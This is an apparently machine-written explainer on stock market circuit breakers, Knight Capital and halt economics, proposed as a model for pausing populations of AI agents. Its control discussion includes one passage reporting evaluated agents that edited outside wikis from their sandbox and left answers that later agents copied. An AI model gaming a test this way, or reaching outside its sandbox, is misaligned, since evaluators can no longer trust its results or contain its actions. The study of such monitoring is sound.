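# Market circuit breakers and trading halts as a precedent for pausing populations of AI agents

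## Trading halts and the proposal to pause AI agents in the same way

In finance, a circuit breaker is an exchange's preset rule for automatically stopping or slowing trading when prices move too far. American stock and futures exchanges adopted their first coordinated circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Economists have disagreed ever since about whether such halts calm a falling market or make it fall faster.

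Some AI safety researchers now want a similar rule for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that plan and take actions through software tools with little human direction. The operator of a large population of agents would measure some total across all of them, such as the number of messages they send one another per minute, and set a limit on it in advance. If the total crossed the limit, all or most of the agents would stop at once, whether or not any particular one had done anything wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes such a pause as the last of several graded responses, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explicitly makes the comparison with stock markets. The precedent needs to show whether a stop triggered by a total can check behaviour that inspecting single agents would miss.

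The name "circuit breaker" causes some confusion because computing already uses it for two other mechanisms, neither of which involves a total taken over many agents. In software engineering, it is code that sits between a program and a service the program depends on. After a set number of failed requests, the code stops sending more for a while, which keeps the program from hanging and gives the service a chance to recover, and then it lets a trial request through. In machine learning, it is a way of training a single model so that its internal processing breaks off when it starts towards a harmful answer. Tomašev and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Zou and colleagues, mention this second kind as a safeguard inside each agent that would exist alongside the market-style halt.

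### How a share price forms, and how selling feeds on itself

Each share has an order book, a list of the prices at which people are currently willing to buy (bids) and sell (offers). Suppose the best bid is $99.90 and the best offer is $100.00, for 300 shares. No trade happens until a buyer raises their bid or a seller lowers their offer. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares immediately can get 300 at $100.00 but has to take the rest from the next offers, at $100.05 and then perhaps $100.20. The share price in the news is the price of the latest trade. A trading halt stops buy and sell orders from being matched, but little else. In *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, a study for the exchange IEX, Connault (2020) found that traders added new orders to the books throughout the halt of 9 March 2020.

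Liquidity is a market's ability to absorb large orders without the price moving much. It depends on how many orders stand near the current price and how fast new ones arrive once those are gone. When liquidity is low, a little selling moves the price a long way, and the new price applies to every share, including the ones nobody sold. In October 1987, only about 3% of publicly traded American shares changed hands while the value of all of them fell by about $1 trillion, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash.

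Falling prices also force some traders to sell. Many traders buy with borrowed money, or hold share-index futures (contracts on the later price of the index) against a deposit called margin. In 1987, according to the task force, a professional whom the exchange classed as a hedger could control $130,000 worth of shares through one index future with a deposit of $7,500. A 6% fall in the index would wipe out that deposit. The broker then demands more money and, if it does not arrive, closes the position by selling into the falling market.

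Buyers have good reason to wait, because they cannot tell how much forced selling is still to come. Some dealers have the job of buying when nobody else will, but they lose capital every time prices drop, until they have to stop as well.

### October 1987 and the Brady report

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October 1987 with news of a larger-than-expected trade deficit and of a bill in Congress to end tax breaks for takeovers. By Friday evening the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost over 9% in the week. Many large investors relied on "portfolio insurance", a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall, in amounts set by a computer model. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a Federal Reserve paper (Carlson, 2007), reports that by that weekend these investors had sold less than the strategy required. Other traders could guess that more sales were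 coming, and some planned to sell first.

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 leading shares fell 508 points, or 22.6%, which Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* lists as the largest one-day decline on record. At ten in the morning, 95 of the S&P 500 shares had not started trading, because the New York Stock Exchange's specialists (the dealers responsible for each share) faced far more sellers than buyers. Reports of completed trades arrived more than an hour late, so investors did not know what they had sold. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding sales by market makers.

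The feedback loop is a good explanation of the 1987 crash, but accounts differ on how far the selling fed on itself. The task force thought the insurers' mechanical sales, and other traders' anticipation of them, had turned a decline into a rout. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, also blamed portfolio insurance for concentrating and speeding up the sales. But the acting head of the futures regulator said its trading data did not match the pattern a downward spiral would require, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange called the insurers only one of many sources of selling. Carlson reports all of these views without siding with any, and notes that many of the sellers were not portfolio insurers.

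Shortly after one o'clock on the Monday, news came out that the SEC's chairman would be interested in discussing "a temporary, very temporary, halt in trading". Rumours spread that the stock exchange was about to close, and traders reportedly sold faster because they feared being locked into their positions. Economists call this the magnet effect, in which the price moves faster towards a limit because people expect a halt and act before it.

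The second incident suggests the opposite. Around noon on Tuesday the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in many index options and futures, and share prices in New York began to rise. They fell again when the futures reopened just after one. A lasting recovery came only later in the afternoon, as companies announced share buybacks. The Federal Reserve had also promised that morning to supply the financial system with money. Because so much happened at once, nobody can say how much of Tuesday's rise came from the suspension.

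President Reagan gave the task force, led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, 60 days to explain the crash. In its report of January 1988, the task force recommended circuit breakers, along with a single agency to oversee the linked markets, unified clearing, consistent margins and better trading records. It claimed that circuit breakers have three benefits. First, a halt gives everyone time to settle debts and find out who is still solvent, which limits the fear of default. Second, it gives time to think and to publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which may attract investors who find the shares cheap. Third, a halt that everyone knows about in advance corrects what the report calls the illusion of liquidity, which is each large investor's belief that he can sell quickly even though all the others plan to do the same.

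The report concedes that halts interfere with hedging and can trap investors who want to get out, but argues that trading stops in a violent market anyway. In October 1987, jammed telephones, clogged order systems and improvised suspensions had stopped it. The report argues that planned halts are better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", and that they have to cover shares, futures and options together. On the Tuesday, the stock exchange had kept program traders off its electronic order system, which removed a group of buyers from the futures market. Futures prices then fell further and pulled share prices down too.

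This is a strong argument that some stop is inevitable, but a weaker one that an automatic stop makes the fall smaller, because the task force had only one crash to study and no coordinated circuit breaker existed during it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis* that John Phelan, who ran the New York Stock Exchange, accepted the analysis but did not endorse additional circuit breakers.

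The exchanges adopted trading halts anyway. In May 1988 a government working group proposed a halt after a 250-point fall in the Dow and a second, two-hour halt if the fall reached 400. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in the Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility* that the halts were meant for the rare event in which the market's own processes seem to break down, and that nobody wanted to interfere with an orderly market that was dropping sharply. A limit based only on the size of a fall would stop trading in both cases. The later *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers* describes a more modest aim for the 1988 rules, which was to replace the improvised halts that occur when liquidity runs out with orderly, planned ones. Today's limits are percentages, with the first halt at a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

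### AI agents and what they do in groups

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can take a general goal, work out the steps and carry them out over a long period, using websites, software and other agents. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva add, in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the same input does not always lead to the same output, which makes even one agent hard to predict.

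Agents in one organisation rarely work alone. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of preparing a financial report, where one agent receives the job and divides it among others. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. Standard message formats let agents find one another and hand over work, and an agent may also create new agents to do part of its task. Agents also share resources such as computing power or a database, so one agent can harm the others without contacting them. If it fills a shared database with near-duplicates, every other agent's searches become less accurate and more expensive.

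Agents can also cause trouble when they all work as intended. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional outage in which companies' agents try to rent spare servers. Agents at the cloud firms mistake the surge of requests for an attack and lock customers out, which shifts the load elsewhere. As with portfolio insurance, a rule that is sensible for one user becomes dangerous when thousands follow it on the same day.

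Emergent collective behaviour is group behaviour that nobody told the members to produce and that may not be visible in any one of them. SIPRI's example is an ant colony. AI agents showed such behaviour in May and June 2026, when OpenAI's evaluation system was testing them on timed questions about public statistics. Each agent worked for an hour or two in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and remembered nothing afterwards. Some of them found that a few small German wikis accepted edits from inside the sandbox. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the public record of what followed, which contains 14,591 page revisions. Although nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, an agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the questions and its answers, and another agent still on the second question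 of the same task could read them.

Copying explains most of the patterns in these agents' behavior. An agent chose a page to write on roughly in proportion to that page's share of the last 100 edits, and it copied its username and wording from what it could see in much the same way. De Marzo and colleagues built three small models, one for each choice, each with a single adjustable number. The models reproduce how many agents gathered on a page, how often each piece of a username recurred, and how the wording differed from page to page. The researchers also conclude that the first agents to write set the convention for all those that come later.

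Inspecting agents one at a time would have caught part of this. Anyone reading one agent's log would have seen it post to an outside website, but not that the notes added up to a shared store of answers that outlasted every agent that wrote in it. A count of outside edits across all test runs would very likely have jumped on 16 June, when 505 new usernames appeared among the test-takers alone. The lighter activity of the weeks before might well have stayed under any reasonable limit.

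Laboratory work gives a clearer example of what single-agent tests miss. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents built on large language models (LLMs) showed no bias when tested alone, but developed a collective preference for particular conventions after repeated interactions. The bias appeared as the agents built up different memories of their exchanges. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes more generally that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from individual agents.

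Tests on single agents may help predict how a population of them will behave. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small model. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a political post and then decided whether to share it. They had first given single agents the same choice, 200 times for every combination of contacts and sharers. An agent almost never shared the post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Forecasts that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared were inaccurate, while forecasts from the full measurements came close to the simulated outcomes, including the point at which a few more initial sharers tip the whole network into sharing.

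So single-agent tests can predict a group's behaviour if the tester knows each agent's surroundings. These agents had no memory and responded only to a short prompt, which made them about as easy to predict as agents can be. An operator with thousands of agents that remember, delegate and create new agents will rarely know the surroundings of each one, and an aggregate limit is appealing because it does not require that knowledge. But a total that looks harmless at the start can belong to a cascade that will take over most of the population. In the same simulations, a post that started with 1.6% of the agents on one sparse network ended with about 73% of them.

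Some of the Brady report's arguments apply better than others to a population of AI agents. Time to find out what has happened is as useful to an operator of agents as to a clearing house. A trading halt may also draw in new buyers, but agents have no obvious counterpart to these buyers, because no outside party steps in to balance a runaway group of agents. Unless someone uses the pause to investigate or repair something, it only postpones the behaviour. Some traders sold on a rumour that the market would close, and agents might similarly hurry to finish before a pause, but only if they could learn that one was near.

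## How exchanges halt and reopen trading

American exchanges use two automatic stops. The market-wide halt stops trading in every share when a share index falls too far in one day. The single-security pause stops trading in one share for a few minutes after a sharp move in its price. Brokers also have to check the orders they send. In August 2012 a broker without adequate checks lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and no exchange-level stop ended the losses.

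### The market-wide halt

Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500 falls a set percentage below its previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Trading stops for at least 15 minutes at either of the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third. If the index closes at 6,000 on a Monday, Tuesday's levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

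The 7% and 13% levels can each halt trading only once a day. Suppose the index falls to 5,580, the 7% level, at 10:00 a.m., trading resumes at 10:15, and the index climbs to 5,700 before falling to 5,500. Trading continues because the 7% halt has already occurred that day. The next halt comes at 5,220, the 13% level, which is about 6.5% below 5,580.

Neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, so trading continues if the index is down 8% at 3:30. A halt that late could run into the closing auction, which sets the day's official prices. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) holds no reopening auctions after 3:50, so a share still halted by then must wait for the closing auction. The 20% level applies all day.

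The SEC (2011) described market-wide halts as a "speed bump" for extremely rapid declines and said they were not intended to keep the market from adjusting to new price levels. But the rule triggers a halt based on the size of a decline, regardless of its speed.

The Brady task force insisted that a halt cover shares, options and futures together, which requires much coordination. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) describes this coordination on the four days in March 2020 when the index fell 7%. Each time, NYSE staff opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses before the index reached the limit. Electronic messages then stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and the options exchanges stopped trading in about 900,000 series of options. The options exchanges later cancelled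 about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts began.

The futures were slower to stop. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) does not subscribe to the data feed that carries the halt message, so its staff listened for the announcement on the telephone call and stopped the futures by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime, and the CME let those trades stand. One of the mechanism's three markets therefore relied on staff to halt trading, although people usually describe the mechanism as automatic.

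A task force of exchanges and regulators reviewed the rule afterwards and found little to change. It recommended a backup reference price in case the S&P 500 became unavailable, because the rule cannot work without one. It also asked the CME to let futures fall by up to 7%, instead of 5%, before the market opened. On three of the four mornings, futures had already hit the 5% limit overnight, and while they were stuck there, traders could not tell from their price whether shares were about to open near the 7% level. The CME made the change in October 2020.

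### The reopening auction

After a halt there is no current price, so the exchanges need a way to find one. The exchange that lists a share keeps accepting orders for the reopening auction, and traders may change or cancel their existing orders there. Other exchanges reject most new orders and send the rest to the listing exchange, so that supply and demand collect in one place.

The auction then sets a single price, normally the one at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $24.00, another 400 at up to $23.50 and another 600 at up to $23.00. Sellers offer 200 shares at $22.50 or more, 300 at $23.00 or more and 500 at $23.50 or more. At $23.00, buyers want 1,300 shares but sellers offer only 500, so 500 can trade. At $23.50, buyers want 700 and sellers offer 1,000, so 700 can trade. At $24.00, sellers still offer 1,000 but buyers want only 300, so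 300 can trade. The auction therefore sets the price at $23.50. Every buyer willing to pay more than that and every seller willing to accept less gets a trade.

The halt lasts at least fifteen minutes. On the NYSE, the dealer responsible for a stock can run its auction by hand if necessary, which may take longer. On two sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, a computer runs the auction within a preset price range. If no price in the range works, the computer widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

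### Why the limits changed from points to percentages

In 1988 the Dow was a little above 2,100, so the first of the two limits, 250 points, was a drop of about 12%. By the end of 1996 the index was above 6,400, and 250 points was less than 4%. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but that October the 550-point halt closed the market after a fall of only about 7%.

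From 1998 the limits were 10%, 20% and 30%, though the NYSE still converted them into points each quarter, using the Dow's average close over the previous month. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker* reports limits of 800, 1,600 and 2,350 points for one quarter, with the first down from 900 the quarter before. An 800-point fall stopped trading for an hour if it came before 2 p.m., for half an hour if it came between 2 and 2:30, and not at all after that.

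A point limit set once a quarter becomes outdated as the market moves. If the Dow averages 8,000 when the exchange sets the limit at 800 points, a 10% fall triggers a halt. If the Dow then slides to 6,400 over the next two months, a halt requires a 12.5% fall, so the rule is looser after the market has weakened.

On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% level, and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. In 2012 the exchanges switched the rule from the 30-company Dow to the S&P 500, lowered the levels to today's 7%, 13% and 20%, began recalculating them daily, and cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes.

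### Pausing a single share

The flash crash also led to trading pauses for individual stocks. The SEC approved the first version as a trial in June 2010, according to its investor bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. That version paused trading only after a stock's price had moved too far. Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, forbids trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the exchanges filed the plan in April 2011. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

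The LULD Plan sets the band around a reference price, the average price of the trades in the last five minutes. For a share in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (an index of about a thousand large American companies) that costs more than $3, the band runs from 5% below the reference price to 5% above. Most other shares above $3 have a 10% band, and cheaper shares have wider ones. For the large companies, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

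A large company's share with a reference price of $25.00 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If a wave of selling uses up the bids and the lowest offer drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state", with unsold shares on offer at the lowest price allowed. Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all of those shares or the sellers withdraw. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. The share then reopens with an auction on that exchange, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains.

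The 15-second wait keeps accidents from halting trading. A single mistaken order can push the price to the edge of the band, but the price rarely stays there, because other traders quickly buy shares that are too cheap.

The band also moves, but only when the average price over the last five minutes is at least 1% away from the reference price. If the average slips to $24.80, the band stays the same. If it slips to $24.60, the band becomes $23.37 to $25.83. A steady decline can therefore be large without triggering a pause. A share that fell 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly, would lose roughly 45% of its value in an hour without touching the band, because it would never be more than about 4% below its reference price.

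The market-wide rule has the opposite weakness. It measures from a fixed point, so it stops slow, orderly declines as well as panics. Anyone who limits the activity of AI agents faces the same choice. A limit measured against the last few minutes would catch a sudden burst of messages but miss a gradual build-up. One measured against a fixed baseline would catch the build-up but also go off whenever the workload grew for ordinary reasons.

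### Price limits in Asia and interruptions in Europe

Many Asian exchanges use daily price limits, which forbid trades outside a band around the previous day's close but leave trading open inside it. The limit is 10% in Taiwan and on mainland China's main boards, and 30% in South Korea. Suppose a Taiwanese share closes at 100 dollars and bad news overnight makes it worth 85. The next day nobody may trade it below 90, so sellers queue at that price, hardly anyone buys, and the share closes at 90. The day after, the lower limit is 81, and the price can reach 85. The limit delays the full fall by a day. An American trading pause would have lasted minutes and ended in an auction at whatever price balanced the orders.

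South Korea also has a market-wide halt. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which relays a report by The Rio Times, gives its trigger levels as 8%, 15% and 20% below the previous close. The KOSPI must stay at or below the first level for a full minute before trading stops. The halt lasts 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction follows. During those 20 minutes traders may cancel orders but not enter new ones, whereas the NYSE accepts new orders throughout a halt. A separate Korean rule, the "sidecar", suspends only computer-driven trades linked to index futures.

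A limit reasonable in one market can be far too tight in another. The Korean exchange stopped trading on 15 October 2026 for the ninth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026). The American market-wide rule has stopped trading on five days since 1988. China introduced an index halt in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week.

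European exchanges mostly rely on "volatility interruptions" in single shares. On Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic market, the system compares each possible trade with two ranges, one around the last traded price and a wider one around the last auction price. If the trade would fall outside either range, it does not go through, and the share switches to an auction lasting a few minutes. The narrower range catches sudden jumps but moves with each trade, so the wider one is needed to catch slow drift. Deutsche Börse has traditionally kept the width of the ranges secret, which makes it harder for traders to rush to trade before the price reaches a limit.

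That secrecy is now in tension with European policy. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has required exchanges since 2018 to be able to halt or constrain trading after large price moves, but it left the design largely to them. In April 2025 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, proposed common standards, though no single European threshold, in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025). Exchanges would have to operate trading halts, price bands or similar mechanisms, and disclose a standard list of information about them, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*. They would also have to consider a security's liquidity, price level and volatility when setting the limits, and base later changes on statistical evidence where possible, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence*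 (2025).

### Trading through the night

American exchanges have had to rethink when a halt should end because trading hours are getting longer. On 10 April 2026 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, up from 16 hours a day (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours*, 2026). Walia (2026), in *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*, lists five exchanges with conditional approval for a new session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They plan to start it on 6 December 2026.

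Few people trade at night, so liquidity is low. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore sets a fixed price band for each share overnight. The band runs from 20% below the lower of two prices, the day's close and the last trade before 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher. A share that closed at $50 and last traded at $54 before 7:45 p.m. could trade overnight between $40.00 and $64.80. The exchanges tested a similar band on data from an existing overnight market and found that it would have affected about one security a night.

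Trading does not pause automatically when a share's price reaches the edge of the overnight band. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges explain that a daytime pause gives traders time to reconsider and bring in more orders before an auction restarts trading, but they expect too few orders at night for an auction to work. The listing exchange may still halt a share if it judges this necessary, and the halt then lasts until the night session ends. The exchanges call the arrangement temporary and expect to replace the fixed bands with moving ones in 2027.

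The night session also created a problem for the 20% market-wide halt, the longest American halt, which lasted "for the remainder of the trading day". That wording had been harmless for years, but with a night session trading would have resumed at nine the same evening, after only a few hours. MIAX Pearl's *SR-PEARL-2026-39* (2026), one of a set of matching proposals from the exchanges, would keep the market closed until at least 4 a.m. MIAX Pearl argues that traders need the time to work out what has happened, and that the large institutions whose judgement matters most after such a fall will mostly not be trading at night. It adds that the overnight bands might keep prices from reaching their new level.

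### Controls inside the firm, and Knight Capital

Exchange halts react to prices. Regulators rely on brokers to catch faulty orders before they reach the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on its orders. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control the checks itself rather than leave them to its customers.

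On 1 August 2012, an accident at Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, exposed gaps in those checks. The SEC's settlement order of October 2013 describes what happened. Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician forgot the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight no longer used but had never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch still started Power Peg.

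Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that did the counting, and nobody had checked whether Power Peg still stopped. From the opening at 9:30, the server kept sending orders for 212 customer requests that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of others.

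Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff couldn't find the cause. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those too. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

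A market-wide halt could not have helped. Knight was buying 80 of the affected stocks and selling the other 74, so its effects on an index largely cancelled out. The single-stock pauses of the time required a price move of at least 10% within five minutes, and could only have stopped the stocks one by one while the servers kept trading the rest. The number of orders was abnormal, and a limit on how many the servers could send for each customer request would very likely have ended the accident within seconds. This is a reason to count AI agents' actions as well as watch their net result, because harmful actions can offset one another in a total.

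Exchanges and brokers have since added "kill switches", which cancel all of a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. The EU made them compulsory under MiFID II. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange at once, and an exchange must be able to cancel the firm's orders too. The EU rules also require the firm's trading system to switch itself off after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

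Some newer controls are more selective. Under the rules in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026), a firm can block all its orders from the night session while trading normally by day. The clearing firm that guarantees its trades can also block them if the trading firm has authorized it to.

### The seven parts of a halt rule

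A halt rule has to specify seven things: the measured quantity, the reference value, the threshold, the scope, the authority to stop, the duration, and the method of reopening. The table lists them for the two American stops and the EU limit on repeated executions.

| Part | US market-wide halt | US single-share pause | EU limit on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | S&P 500 index | Best bid and offer for the share | Number of repeated executions |
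| Reference value | Previous day's close | Average trade price over five minutes | None, as the count starts at zero |
| Threshold | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | Usually 5% or 10% either way, for 15 seconds | A number the firm chooses in advance |
| Scope | All shares, with related options and futures | One share, on all exchanges | One firm's trading system |
| Authority | Automatic for shares and options; CME staff stop futures | The listing exchange, under a fixed rule | The firm's own software |
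| Duration | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Five minutes, with possible extensions | Until an employee ends it |
| Reopening | An auction in each share | An auction on the listing exchange | An employee's decision |

The parts of a halt rule depend on one another, most clearly in the overnight rules. The exchanges had no reopening method they trusted, so they made every night-time halt last until morning. The operator of an agent population would have much the same problem. An auction restarts a market by finding a price that balances the waiting orders, but the waiting tasks of a thousand agents have no such price. The EU limit on repetition is a closer model because it leaves the restart to a person, but that person needs some way to tell whether the fault is gone. Knight's staff couldn't tell, and their first attempt at a repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

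## Economic models of whether a halt calms a market

Economic models that focus on the halt itself tend to favour circuit breakers, because traders can use the time to learn more and reconsider. Models that focus on the minutes before a halt tend to count against circuit breakers, because traders who see it coming may hurry to trade while they still can. Economists have relied on such models because, as Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, real halts are rare.

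### Buyers who do not know what price they will pay

In 1991 Greenwald and Stein based a case for halts on what they called transactional risk, the risk a buyer takes by sending an order before knowing what price it will get. A market order buys at the best price available when it reaches the exchange. On a quiet day that is within a cent or two of the price on the screen. In a crash, thousands of other orders may arrive first, and the price on the screen may be out of date, as it was in October 1987.

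A textbook rule for cautious investors shows how much this can matter. The investor buys a number of shares equal to

expected gain per share ÷ (caution × variance of the gain),

where the variance is the square of the typical surprise. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $100, give or take $5, and expects to pay $90. With caution set at 0.01, the order is 10 ÷ (0.01 × 25), or 40 shares. Now suppose the price paid is also uncertain, give or take $10. The variance rises to 25 + 100 = 125, and the order shrinks to 8 shares. The share looks as cheap as before, but the investor wants only a fifth as many.

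When many buyers hold back like this, the price falls further than the news warrants. A limit order, which caps the price a buyer will pay, only partly solves the problem. It fills when sellers keep coming, and they may be selling because they know something bad. Greenwald and Stein argued that neither kind of order lets a buyer account for everything that matters, and that the resulting pricing error is large when selling is heavy.

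A well-designed halt gives buyers the missing information by showing them roughly where the reopening auction will settle, and it lets them change their orders before anything trades. In the example, this removes the uncertainty about the price paid, and the order goes back to 40 shares. *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012) describes the effect as an incentive for more buyers who trade on value to enter the market.

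The argument depends on those buyers existing. If the share has fallen to $90 because it is now worth $90, better information about the price gives nobody a reason to buy. The halt also has to produce information, so an exchange that only stopped trading for 15 minutes would get little of the benefit. The argument covers buyers during a halt but not sellers who see one coming.

### Price limits as insurance

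Kodres and O'Brien (1994), in *The Existence of Pareto-Superior Price Limits*, studied a related delay in futures markets, between an investor's decision to trade and the order's execution. Prices can move during that delay, a danger they call implementation risk. In their model, no contract insures against this risk, but price limits can provide partial insurance.

Suppose a flour mill decides to buy wheat futures, and a farmer decides to sell them, when the price is $6.00 a bushel. Before their orders fill, news may move the price to $6.60 or $5.40. If the exchange forbids trades more than 30 cents from $6.00, the mill's order cannot fill at $6.60 and the farmer's cannot fill at $5.40. Each gives up the chance of a much better price in return for protection against a much worse one. Someone who is not on the trading floor to change an order the instant news arrives may prefer the limit.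 But some orders will not fill at all, and a mill that still needs wheat may have to pay the higher price the next day.

Kodres and O'Brien show that when news about the goods' real value drives prices, well-chosen price limits can be "Pareto superior" to free trading, meaning that they make some traders better off and none worse off, judged before anyone knows the news.

This result is surprising given the usual argument for halts. Draus and Van Achter argue that a halt helps when prices fall because sellers need cash, but only delays the fall when the cause is bad news. That argument is about how quickly prices become accurate, while Kodres and O'Brien consider how much risk each trader carries, so a limit can slow price changes and still leave traders better off.

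Their model nonetheless gives only narrow support for a market-wide halt, because it covers price limits rather than halts and does not show that a limit makes a fall smaller. In her later review of the theory, Kodres writes that in most models that take unimpeded trading as their standard, any stoppage does harm because prices then fail to reflect all the available information. She describes the earlier model as one of the exceptions.

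### Sellers who fear being shut out

Subrahmanyam's 1994 article *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* provided the theory behind the magnet effect. In his model, traders have to buy or sell for reasons of their own, and a halt might stop them from doing so in time. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review on the British government's website, explains that as the price nears the limit, investors anxious about losing the chance to trade bring their trades forward, which makes prices more volatile. The early trades also arrive when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so each one moves the price more.

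A small example shows where the incentive comes from. A fund bought shares at $100 and has to sell them today to pay its clients. The price is now $94, and trading will halt if it falls to $93. The fund has two choices.

- If it sells everything now, its own order pushes the price down and it gets $93.40 a share on average, a known loss of $6.60.
- If it sells gradually over the afternoon, it gets $94.00 on average, provided the price stays above $93.

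If the price reaches $93, the halt locks the fund in. Trading is equally likely to restart at $95 or $90, an average of $92.50, and paying the clients late costs the fund 90 cents a share. Each locked-in share is therefore worth $91.60 to the fund.

If *p* is the chance that the price reaches $93, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 94.00 + *p* × 91.60. At a 10% chance, waiting is worth $93.76 and the fund waits; at 40%, it is worth $93.04 and the fund sells at once. Waiting and selling at once are worth the same at a 25% chance. A fund that disliked uncertainty would value the gamble between $95 and $90 at less than its average, so it would sell at once even at some chances below 25%.

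The fund would show some of this caution even without a halt rule, because a falling price is bad for any seller. But it could still sell after the price fell below $93, at perhaps $92.80, so it would wait to sell until the chance of reaching $93 was 50%. When the chance is between 25% and 50%, the fund sells early only because the exchange has a circuit breaker.

Its sale then raises the chance for everyone else. Suppose the chance starts at 27%. The fund sells, the price drops to $93.70, and the chance rises to 38%. A second fund, which loses a little less by being locked in, sells when the chance is above 35%, so it sells too and the chance rises to 55%. A third fund, which sells above 45%, follows, and the price reaches $93. Without the halt rule, all three would have kept waiting at 27%.

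The chain happens only if sellers have deadlines and can see the limit, and too few buyers are nearby. If enough buyers recognised that the funds were selling in a hurry rather than on bad news, they would buy the shares at $93.70 and the chain would stop. Subrahmanyam suggested in 1995 that exchanges might decide at random when to halt, so that no particular price would be the last chance to sell. Sellers could still be shut out, but they would have less reason to rush all at once. Deutsche Börse keeps its price ranges secret for a similar reason.

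Draus and Van Achter cite a 1990 model by Morris in which two markets trade the same asset but only one has a circuit breaker. When that market halts, orders move to the other. Morris, like the Brady task force before him, concluded that halts should cover both markets.

### Selling because others might sell

The three funds had a reason to sell that day, but Draus and Van Achter study investors who do not yet know whether they will need cash. Their model draws on the theory of bank runs, in which people withdraw money only because they expect others to.

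Investors can sell early or late, and a shock between the two dates may force them to raise cash. The market can absorb only so many shares at once, so anyone who expects the others to sell early would rather sell early too than get a worse price later. This leads to a "market run", in which investors sell shares they may never have needed to sell.

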